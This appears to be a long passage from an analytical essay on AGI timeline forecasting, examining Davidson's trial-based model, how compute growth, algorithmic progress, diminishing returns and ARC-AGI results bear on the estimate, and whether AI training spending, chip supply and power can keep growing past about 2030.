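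Counting only record runs also misses some progress. GPT-5 did not set a compute record, so it would not count as a trial, even though it was part of the faster capability trend since 2024. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast.

Faster input growth raises the probability of AGI in each year. This follows only if an order of magnitude (OOM) of input adds the same chance of AGI whether developers cross it in 18 months or five years. If researchers need time to learn how to use larger runs, faster growth lowers the chance of AGI per OOM, which offsets part of that increase. Davidson's formula doesn't account for this delay.

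Faster input growth moves the probability of AGI from later years to earlier ones. It does not raise the total probability, because a method that would fail at every scale will still fail if those scales are reached sooner.

### Whether the starting estimate already includes fast growth

A forecaster who bases the first-trial probability on past technologies may already be including the effect of rapid input growth. Davidson's examples of scientific success include the atom bomb and the Moon landing, both of which followed huge increases in funding. If such cases influenced the 1/300 figure, adding trials for AI's growing budgets counts the effect of funding growth twice.

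Davidson says he tried to avoid this and advises anyone who did not to give more weight to calendar-year trials. He also tested the assumption that a typical field's workforce grows by 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%. This lowered his researcher-based estimate from 8% to 5.1%, not far above the calendar-year figure.

The same correction has a large effect on the illustration. Suppose 1/300 already reflects compute growth of 0.4 OOM a year. Each year before 2010 then counts as half a trial and each year since as about 1.6, so the estimate for 2036 falls from 7.4% to 4.4%. The surge still triples the chance, which would have been only 1.5% if compute had kept growing slowly. The estimate therefore depends about as much on what counts as normal growth as on how fast compute actually grew, and there is no good data on normal growth for most of Davidson's comparisons.

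### What failed trials say about compute-driven models

If compute brings AGI closer, each tenfold increase in compute that doesn't produce AGI is evidence against the models that expected it soonest. Davidson accounts for this with a hyperprior, a set of weights on competing versions of his model. He multiplies each weight by the probability its version gave to there being no AGI by 2020, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

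He compared a calendar-year version with a compute version in which a doubling of compute is worth as much as a doubling of research. The formula implies that the chance of no AGI by 2020 was about 82% under the calendar-year version and only about 24% under the compute version. The two versions started with equal weight, and the compute version's weight then fell from 50% to 23%. With the $100 billion budget, the combined estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 dropped from 13% to 8.3%.

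The correction is much smaller for his preferred exchange rate, at which one doubling of research counts as much as five doublings of compute. At that rate, the chance of no AGI by 2020 was about 61%, so this version kept 43% of the weight, and the combined estimate fell only from 8.4% to 7.8%. The absence of AGI by 2020 therefore rules out little except the models in which compute matters most.

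Models with a late start are barely penalized for AGI not having arrived yet. The evolution anchor's weight rose from 50% to 55%, mainly because it gave AGI no chance until training runs reached 10²¹ FLOP, which left few predictions that could fail.

The years since 2020 have tested late-start models a little more. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by 3.2 orders of magnitude. The even spread gave about a 14% chance of AGI over that range, whereas calendar-year trials gave 1.6% for 2021 to 2026. A forecaster who weighted the two equally at the end of 2020 would now give the even spread about 47% of the weight, so six years of very rapid growth without AGI are only weak evidence against it.

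### Whether the trials mean anything

Researchers build on earlier work, so AI research is not a series of independent draws. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, yet the model gives that year a higher chance than any later one. Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic and suggests that anyone who thinks early success was impossible should start the count later.

He also tested models in which AGI requires several independent achievements. In these models, the annual chance of AGI starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He set each model to give the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years as his basic model. The estimate for 2036 then rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with 100. Models in which researchers must complete the steps in order also gave estimates within a factor of about two of the basic model's after 50 years.

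His more general reply is that nobody has to believe in the trials. With one virtual success, the model gives a probability of

(N − 1) / ((N + n − 2)(N + n − 1))

that AGI arrives in trial n. A forecaster can treat this as a direct statement of uncertainty about how many years, researchers or FLOP AGI will take. Davidson argues that other reasonable distributions would change the estimate for 2036 by less than a factor of two if they kept the same initial difficulty, the same response to failure and the same forecasts of inputs. He discusses the objection further in his response to Hajek and Strasser's review, and concedes that his argument is not watertight.

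This defence works only while the forecaster has no idea how many steps remain, since for all they know the next one could be the last. In Davidson's example, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that researchers will complete a single unfinished step by 2036. If three independent steps are unfinished, and researchers have been working on all of them since 1956, the chance of completing all three by then is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Good evidence about what AI systems still cannot do could therefore outweigh the whole effect of the compute surge.

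## Why capability may respond weakly or late, and what each explanation implies

The estimates so far assume that each extra order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute brings AGI closer. If it does, capability should have improved faster after 2010, but progress sped up only in some fields and at different dates. Four things could explain this: steady algorithmic progress diluted the effect of the surge, the returns to compute diminished, the effect came late, or the available tests were too poor to detect it. Only diminishing returns would be a direct reason not to raise the AGI estimate.

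### How large a break to expect

The simplest assumption is that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Some data fit this well. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) discusses OpenAI's charts for o1, an early reasoning model, whose accuracy on a mathematics test for elite high-school students rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. On this assumption, capability rises 3.25 times as fast when compute growth increases from 0.2 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year.

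Better algorithms also raise capability, and did so before 2010. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, they add 0.48 OOM a year to effective compute. In that case, effective compute grew by 0.68 OOM a year before the surge and 1.13 afterwards, so the slope of capability becomes only about 1.7 times as steep.

A break of that size is slightly smaller than the 2024 acceleration in the ECI, so it could easily have gone undetected in the patchy records from around 2010.

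Other estimates of algorithmic progress lead to a different answer. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that methods for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 0.4 OOM a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) accounts for a gain of 3,360 times over the same period in large training runs, but only about 76 times in small ones.

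| Estimate of efficiency growth | OOM a year | Expected rise in the slope of capability |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | 0 | 3.3 times |
| Small language models, 2012–2023 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.17 | 2.2 times |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 (OpenAI) | 0.23 | 2.0 times |
| Large language models, 2012–2023 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.32 | 1.9 times |
| Language models, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 0.39 | 1.8 times |
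| Threefold a year | 0.48 | 1.7 times |
| Sixfold a year (Epoch AI) | 0.78 | 1.5 times |

The last column assumes that efficiency grew at the same rate before and after 2010, but none of these estimates covers the earlier period. Grace attributed about half of the progress in chess to hardware. If the same was true of learning systems, their efficiency grew about as fast as compute before 2010, by 0.2 OOM a year. If efficiency growth then rose to 0.48 OOM a year, the expected break would be 2.8-fold and easier to detect.

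### Steady algorithmic progress

If algorithmic progress diluted the surge, the argument from inputs still holds, but the effect is smaller. If a forecaster counts trials in effective compute, with efficiency growing threefold a year throughout, each year since 2010 counts as about 1.7 earlier years instead of 3.25. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's formula then gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, compared with 2.6% without a surge and 7.4% with trials counted in training compute alone.

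This explanation requires algorithms to have improved at their own pace, regardless of compute. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt that. They replaced the components of a small Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9.

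They also trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical 2023 compute budget, they estimate that switching to an early Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between model size and training data cuts it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total explained gain.

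If efficiency gains depend on scale, faster growth in compute also speeds up measured algorithmic progress. If 88% of a 0.32 OOM annual gain shrinks in proportion when compute grows more slowly, efficiency would have grown by only about 0.13 OOM a year before 2010. The expected break in capability would then be about threefold, nearly as large as if algorithms had never improved.

This calculation extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The Transformer dates from 2017, so its advantage over the LSTM cannot show how algorithms improved before 2010. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion. When the researchers raised or lowered the difference in scaling by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they acknowledge that better tuning might narrow the gap between the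 LSTM and the Transformer.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all include the same twofold improvement. The series gains about 63% in efficiency each year relative to an LSTM, but shows no annual gain relative to an ordinary Transformer, because that advantage stays at twofold. A steady rate of algorithmic progress may therefore come from applying one old idea at ever larger scales.

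Some dilution is still likely, because chess and Go programs gained from better software long before 2010. But there is no good evidence that learning systems became three times as efficient every year in that period.

### Diminishing returns

Each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the one before. OpenAI's 2020 research on scaling laws found that a language model's loss falls as a very small power of training compute:

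L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Halving the loss therefore takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Forethought points out that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the computation it required grew as the 20th power of the desired accuracy.

These poor returns to compute do not explain a missing break in the capability trend, however, because the surge still triples the pace of improvement. Under this law, compute growth of 0.2 OOM a year lowers the loss by 2.3% a year, and growth of 0.65 OOM lowers it by 7.2%. Halving the loss takes 30 years at the old rate and just over nine at the new one.

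The break shrinks only if each OOM adds less than the previous one did. Forethought sees signs of this in the later Chinchilla scaling law, whose curve bends so that better results require even more compute than a power law implies. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, which would produce such a bend. Gundlach and colleagues put this floor at 1.9. If a model starts at 3.8 and each step halves its distance from the floor, the loss falls by 25%, then 17%, then 10%. But this floor doesn't necessarily limit what a system can do.

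Economists have tracked rising research inputs over a longer period. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of output divided by the number of researchers. In the United States, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Economy-wide productivity growth slowed by a factor of about 1.8 despite the extra research.

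Their case studies show similar declines. Doubling computer chip density every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year for chips, 5% for crop yields and 10% for the average firm in their sample.

In the chip industry, research effort and chip density both grew fairly steadily. AI training compute, by contrast, began to grow several times as fast around 2010, so the chip industry's history doesn't show that such a surge should have no effect on output. An industry that needs growing inputs to keep up its pace could still speed up if those inputs grew faster.

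Bloom and colleagues tentatively suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so quickly because research effort rose so sharply. If a field uses up its easier improvements sooner when it spends more, part of any surge in spending goes to harder problems. AI developers could have faced the same problem after 2010.

This would lower the estimated chance of AGI by 2036. If each order of magnitude of training compute since 2010 has been worth half as much as before, the chance falls from 7.4% to 4.1%. If it has been worth less than a third as much, the surge has not raised the chance.

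The evidence for such a steep fall is weak. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and its time horizon was four or five times as long. GPT-4 increased compute by a similar factor over GPT-3, and its time horizon was 36 times as long. On that measure, the returns to each tenfold increase in compute rose, although better methods contributed to both gains.

Extra compute may improve capability less when it goes into newer kinds of training. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) concluded that reinforcement learning scales surprisingly poorly and mostly helps models make productive use of longer chains of thought. Ord therefore expected less progress from growth in compute, and longer timelines to AGI. The best capability scores have since risen at least as fast as before, but this does not refute his conclusion about training, because the gains could also come from developers using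 more compute on each answer.

Small improvements can also matter more than they appear to. Forethought argues that the real-world effects of AI may grow much faster than technical measures of its quality. For example, if a task has 100 steps and any mistake causes failure, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time. Halving the error rate to 0.5% per step raises the completion rate to 61%.

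### Language models' late arrival at the compute frontier

The surge in compute may have taken years to reach the systems that could turn it into general capability. People can write almost any intellectual problem as text, so a language model can attempt tests in many fields. Epoch AI estimates that the largest language models caught up with the overall compute frontier around mid-2020 (90% interval: April 2019 to December 2021), about when GPT-3 came out.

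Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, about twice the yearly growth factor at the frontier. At that pace, language models could close an eightfold gap with the frontier in three years. A gap of that size equals about a year and a half of frontier growth. The gap was larger if compute for the biggest language models grew faster than for notable ones in general. Even so, late access to compute probably explains a delay of only a few years, far less than the 14 years between the two breaks.

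A fixed delay postpones the effect of the surge but does not reduce it. In 2012, a ten-year lag would have removed most of the benefit a forecaster expected over the following decade. By 2026, compute has grown quickly for 16 years, so the same lag changes the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 only slightly. It rises from 7.4% to 8.0%, because training runs since 2016 would not yet count as failures to produce AGI.

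Thresholds are harder to forecast. If a skill appears only above some level of compute, scores on a test of that skill can stay near zero through years of compute growth and then jump, with no earlier sign of how far away the threshold was.

### ARC-AGI-1: delay or a change of method

The best-known case of low scores during rapid scaling is ARC-AGI-1, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorised answers should not help. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

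Most of the scores below are from *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024). The o3 results are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and the latest score is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The systems were tested on different sets of tasks, so small differences in score mean little.

| System | Year | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Direct answer | 0% |
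| Winner of the first contest | 2020 | Brute-force search through simple programs | 20% |
| Best contest entry | 2023 | Early test-time training | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Direct answer | 5% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | Reasoning before answering | 18% |
| GPT-4o with program search | 2024 | Writes and tests thousands of programs per task | 43% |
| MindsAI | 2024 | Retrains the model on each task's examples | 55.5% |
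| o3 preview | 2024 | Long reasoning, many attempts | 75.7–87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | Long reasoning | 97.5% |

Direct answers scored near zero from GPT-3 to GPT-4, despite the large increase in training compute. Scores then rose very quickly in late 2024. The benefits of scaling may have arrived late, or scaling may have failed and a new method succeeded.

Several facts favour a change of method as the explanation. Models that answer without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), even though developers had kept scaling them. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that every top team in the 2024 contest used a method that adapts to each task during the test. Contestants limited to about $10 of compute also did about as well as those allowed $10,000, so large amounts of compute were not essential.

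But the new methods relied on what scaling had already produced. GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered directly, yet the researcher Ryan Greenblatt got 43% from the same model by having it write and debug programs. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (2025) found that a language model retrained on each task did far worse without its pre-training, so most of the performance came from knowledge the model already had. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) likewise concludes that a model's knowledge still limits how well it can reason.

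How much scale these methods need is uncertain. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) found that larger models did significantly better on ARC-AGI-1, except when the researchers retrained the model during the test. Part of the benchmark may not require scale at all, since all the 2020 contest entries combined would have scored 49% without a large language model.

A simple delay therefore fits the evidence poorly, because with a simple delay the largest models should eventually have done well without a new method. A new method that used knowledge from earlier scaling fits better. Nobody has shown how well o3's kind of reasoning would have worked on a model as small as GPT-2, so we can't tell how much of that scaling was necessary.

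This conclusion weakens the case for counting each increase in compute as a separate chance of reaching AGI. If progress also needs new methods, a forecaster should give more weight to trials based on researchers or calendar years. But long flat periods are weaker evidence that AGI is far off than they seem, because a new method can exploit years of accumulated scaling at once. Chollet and colleagues took the low scores from 2020 to early 2024 as a sign that progress towards AGI had stalled, but extrapolating from those scores would have failed to predict o3's higher ones.

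The size of the later rise is less certain than its timing. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and a publicly released version scored 53% at a medium setting. The ARC Prize Foundation believes developers have since trained models on large numbers of similar tasks, whether deliberately or not. Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning even though the prompt had not mentioned that numbering.

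Scores also improved on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test that takes people about five minutes per task instead of 30 seconds. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) treated a persistent gap between the two versions as a fundamental limitation. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the original test and 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% and 90.4%, narrowing the gap from 36 percentage points to 7.

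### Capability has no natural scale

A break in capability can also appear or vanish because of the units used to measure it. Suppose a system improves at a constant rate and its test scores follow a logistic curve. Its yearly scores might be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Progress seems to speed up until the score reaches 50% and then slow down.

Now suppose its rate of improvement triples the following year. The score rises from 95.3% to 99.8%, a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 7.2 points the year before, so progress appears to slow when it has actually sped up. A benchmark close to saturation can therefore hide a surge even when researchers measure every score perfectly.

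Converting the scores back to the logistic scale would recover the tripling only if we knew the right curve, and we can't infer that curve from the systems' ranking.

The same objection applies to the evidence for diminishing returns. Bloom and colleagues call the flow of ideas constant when it produces constant exponential growth, a definition they concede is convenient. They say a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on their paper, points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones combined. If output is measured by density added instead of percentage growth, chip researchers became far more productive.

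Changing the scale used to measure capability does not change the date a program first beat the world champion, or the order in which systems reached a given level. If either chess or image recognition shows a change in 2012 while the other stays straight, rescaling can make the two series match only if each gets its own scale. The uneven timing across fields is therefore more informative than the exact size of any break.

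Agreement between several measures also helps, but only if they do not share the same distortion. The ECI and METR's time horizon both depend more on long, difficult problems as models improve. If these problems separate strong models more sharply than easier problems do, both measures could exaggerate an acceleration at about the same time.

If measurement problems alone explain why no break appears around 2010, its absence should not change the AGI estimate. Future breaks should be easier to find. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. If measured capability persistently failed to respond to a new surge in inputs, that would therefore be much stronger evidence than the missing break around 2010.

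### How far a weak break should move the estimate

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much these explanations matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks progress towards AGI is equally likely to follow training compute or calendar time. If the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 7.4% under the compute hypothesis and 2.6% under the calendar-time hypothesis, the forecaster's initial combined estimate is 5.0%.

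The forecaster then learns that no clear, general break in capability appeared around 2010. The likelihoods in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Situation | Chance of a weak break if compute drives progress | Chance if it does not | New weight on compute | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good records, threefold break expected | 20% | 90% | 18% | 3.5% |
| Good records, 1.7-fold break expected | 50% | 90% | 36% | 4.3% |
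| Patchy records, 1.7-fold break expected | 80% | 90% | 47% | 4.9% |
| Effect delayed until after the records end | 90% | 90% | 50% | 5.0% |

In the first row, the forecaster multiplies each starting weight of 50% by the chance of a weak break, which gives 10% for compute and 45% for calendar time. The new weight on compute is 10/55, or 18%. The estimate becomes 0.18 × 7.4% + 0.82 × 2.6%, or about 3.5%.

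A weak break lowers the estimate substantially only when a large break was likely and the records would have shown it. The years around 2010 are closest to the third row, where the estimate barely changes. Someone who thinks efficiency gains depend on scale should expect a larger break. If, even with patchy records, that expectation lowers the chance of a weak break from 80% to 60%, the estimate falls to 4.5%.

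Diminishing returns differ because they also reduce the chance of AGI if compute does drive progress. If each order of magnitude of compute is worth half as much as before, that chance falls from 7.4% to 4.1%, and the combined estimate starts at about 3.4% before the forecaster considers any capability record.

Weak breaks in vision, speech and Go should not count as three independent pieces of evidence. All three fields improved through deep learning, so their records share many of the same causes of delay. Applying the first row's likelihoods three times would cut the weight on compute to about 1%, which is far more confidence than three related and incomplete records justify.

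## Whether the growth in spending can last, and what follows if it cannot

Spending on AI training probably cannot keep growing at its recent rate much beyond the early 2030s. If training compute returned to its old growth rate after 2030, the illustrative chance of AGI by the end of 2036 would fall from 7.4% to 4.5%, still well above the 2.6% for a world without the surge. A slowdown would also lower the chance of AGI in each later year, so some forecasters argue that AGI will come either soon or much later.

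### The ceiling on budgets

Training budgets could outgrow the economy for years because they started out tiny. Grok 4's run cost about $500 million in mid-2025. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by Benjamin Todd updated in October 2026, puts $10 trillion at just under 10% of world output, so 1% is roughly $1 trillion. A $500 million budget has to grow 2,000-fold to get there. If it grows by a factor of g each year, the number of years is

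t = ln(2000) / ln(g).

If the cost of a training run grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, as Cottier and colleagues estimate, a single run would cost 1% of world output in 8.7 years, in early 2034. At Epoch AI's more recent figure of 3.5, a run would reach that share in 2031. Economic growth of 3% a year would delay the 2034 date by only about four months.

The cost of buying the hardware reaches the ceiling sooner. GPT-4's chips cost 20 times as much to buy as the share of their value used up in its final training run. If the same ratio held for Grok 4, its hardware was worth about $10 billion. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the hardware for a record run would cost $1 trillion by late 2030, and about five years later it would cost as much as the world produces in a year.

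Long before that, growth in budgets would have to slow to the growth rate of whatever pays for them. Suppose budgets grew with the economy at 3% a year, while each dollar bought 1.4 times as much computation as the year before. Training compute would then grow by 0.16 OOM a year, almost exactly its rate before 2010. The increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4 took five years and would take 20 at that pace.

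Spending need not stop at 1%. 80,000 Hours compares spending of trillions of dollars on AI with railway investment during the industrial revolution. But if spending grows 2.4-fold a year, a limit ten times higher would allow only another two and a half years of growth.

### How earlier forecasts fared

In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how long training compute could keep doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had found. At Google's cloud prices, the model that the trend implied for the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million to train. The cost would have passed that of finding the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, in May 2023, and the entire GDP of the United States in June 2026. If the computation a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP only 11 months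 later. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have done so.

They were right about that trend, which would have required a training run of about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by July 2025, a thousand times Grok 4's total. But they also expected progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute, yet compute grew 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4. They thought the main obstacle to larger models was arguably the difficulty of coordinating many processors. The largest language model they discussed had used 4,480 GPUs, but xAI later trained Grok 3 on a cluster of more than 100,000.

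CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* likewise reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. Growth in compute had slowed from its pace in the 2010s, but demand has since been strong, with revenue from frontier AI more than tripling each year.

Epoch AI published projections in 2022 that assumed the fast trend would eventually give way to something like Moore's law. Its three scenarios differed mainly in how quickly computation became cheaper:

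| Scenario | Time for computation to become ten times cheaper | Fast growth lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 8 years | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 18 years | 5% |

Simulations that combined these scenarios projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an upper limit of 1.4 × 10²⁶. Training Grok 4 took 3.6 times that upper limit. Epoch AI stressed that it was projecting past trends and not giving its best predictions, but the projections were too low after only three years.

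Predictions of when growth will slow can't be tested yet, because even the bearish scenario puts the slowdown around 2030. Epoch AI's median projection for training compute in 2030 was about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Reaching that from Grok 4's level would take growth of only about 2.7-fold a year, so the projection could still be right if growth slows soon.

This record is a reason to distrust precise dates, but it does not show that growth can continue. GPT-3's estimated cost of $4.6 million was more than five orders of magnitude below 1% of world output. Grok 4's estimated cost was 3.3 orders of magnitude below that level, and the cost of its hardware was only about two orders of magnitude below it.

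### What forecasters expect now

Epoch AI argued in 2025, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, that growth would slow well before money ran out. Investors do not know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they are likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products bring in, and then decide about the next. Each step takes longer than the one before because it requires more construction:

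| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

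Lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was growing that stock 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a developer would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI adjusts for lead times and puts the date at about 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5-fold a year.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that investors wait for results. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such projects usually take a year or two, and companies can start on permits before they have the funding. The argument also concerns a developer's total compute, and training runs can grow faster than that total if developers use a larger share of their chips for training. Epoch AI expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two for this reason.

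Ord expected capability growth to slow for a different reason. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, early in 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought reinforcement learning could still grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. By October, according to 80,000 Hours, it accounted for most training compute, so developers have used up much of that room for growth. Ord had also expected a slight slowdown in 2026, but public capability scores rose faster instead. His main prediction, for 2027 onward, can't be tested yet.

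Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has two parts. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, AC (algorithmic efficiency times training compute):

Y ∝ (AC)^γ.

Algorithms improve as researchers spend compute E on experiments, but each improvement can make the next one harder to find:

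dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

In the long run, efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, the time horizon grows at γ(1 + λ/β)g. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues use estimates of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, fourfold growth in compute each year doubles the time horizon about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. If compute only doubled each year, the time horizon would take nearly 14 months to double.

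OpenAI's own forecast has its spending growth slowing from about 2028. Under the model, AI systems would then complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

They checked the relationship between compute and time horizon by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained in nearly the same way at every size. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as their model predicts, but it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. When they allowed for that, the projected delay in reaching week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

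The 2024 acceleration is a more serious problem for this forecast. Whitfill and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate from 2019 to 2025, but METR's time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024. In their model, that pace would require training compute to grow about tenfold a year, but it has grown four- or fivefold. Something besides compute therefore contributed, so slower compute growth might reduce progress by less than they predict. Their results are better treated as an estimate of what happens if compute is the only constraint.

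### Money at the end of 2026

Company accounts show no slowdown yet. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, or about 0.7% of world output, although some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary computing. They spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending is growing about 1.7-fold a year.

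The companies plan to spend more in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", Google expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* gives a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the large data-centre operators. SpaceX expects its investment to rise from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*.

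These forecasts imply that investment by the four largest spenders will keep growing, but more slowly. A rise from $730 billion to $1 trillion is 37% growth, and the Bank of America figure implies 59%. Training costs have grown at least 2.4-fold a year, which developers can sustain only if training takes a growing share of investment. Once that share stops rising, investment growth of 40–60% and cheaper computation would together roughly double training compute each year. That is 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, very roughly halfway between the rates before and after 2010 on a logarithmic scale.

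Cash is becoming a constraint. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the latest 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at every company except Microsoft. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four lost $900 billion in market value the day they published their results. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion the same way.

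Companies that borrow may still be able to increase their spending. Google's quarterly cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, to $31 billion, and demand for its data centres exceeds what it can supply. It has also signed purchase commitments of $924 billion, so part of its future spending is already hard to cancel. But outside investors now have to approve the growth in spending, and a few bad quarters could slow it sooner than any limit set by world output.

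### Chips, power and time

Limits on chip production may slow the growth of compute even if investors keep paying. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips. Doubling AI chip production once more would use up the rest. After that, it could grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, which depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

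80,000 Hours thinks ASML might supply only enough machines to raise world chip production by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, available compute would grow by about 50% a year, or a little under 0.2 OOM. Limits on chip supply and limits on money would therefore each slow compute growth to about its pre-2010 rate.

Electricity is a less strict limit. AI chips could use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would use 40%. Developers could afford to pay two or three times the usual price because power is a small part of the cost of running AI, but new power plants need permits and skilled workers as well as money.

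Longer training runs will also stop adding to the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that, on current trends, the largest runs will last a full year by about 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. Developers are unlikely to train for longer than a year under present conditions. If compute has been growing fivefold a year and runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year without longer runs.

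Some bottlenecks are already visible. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 investment plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. The cut is only 3% of Microsoft's budget, but the late deliveries are the kind of delay Epoch AI had in mind.

### What a temporary surge does to the estimate

A temporary surge in compute can still raise the chance of AGI. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2010 had known that fast growth would last exactly 20 years, until the end of 2030. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's formula would have given a 16.7% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, compared with 6.9% if compute had kept growing at the old rate.

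By the end of 2026, most of those additional trials have already failed, so the estimate depends on how much fast growth is still to come:

| Growth of training compute | Trials, 2027–2036 | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast throughout | 32.5 | 7.4% |
| Fast to 2030, then the old rate | 19 | 4.5% |
| Fast to 2028, then doubling every year | 18.5 | 4.4% |
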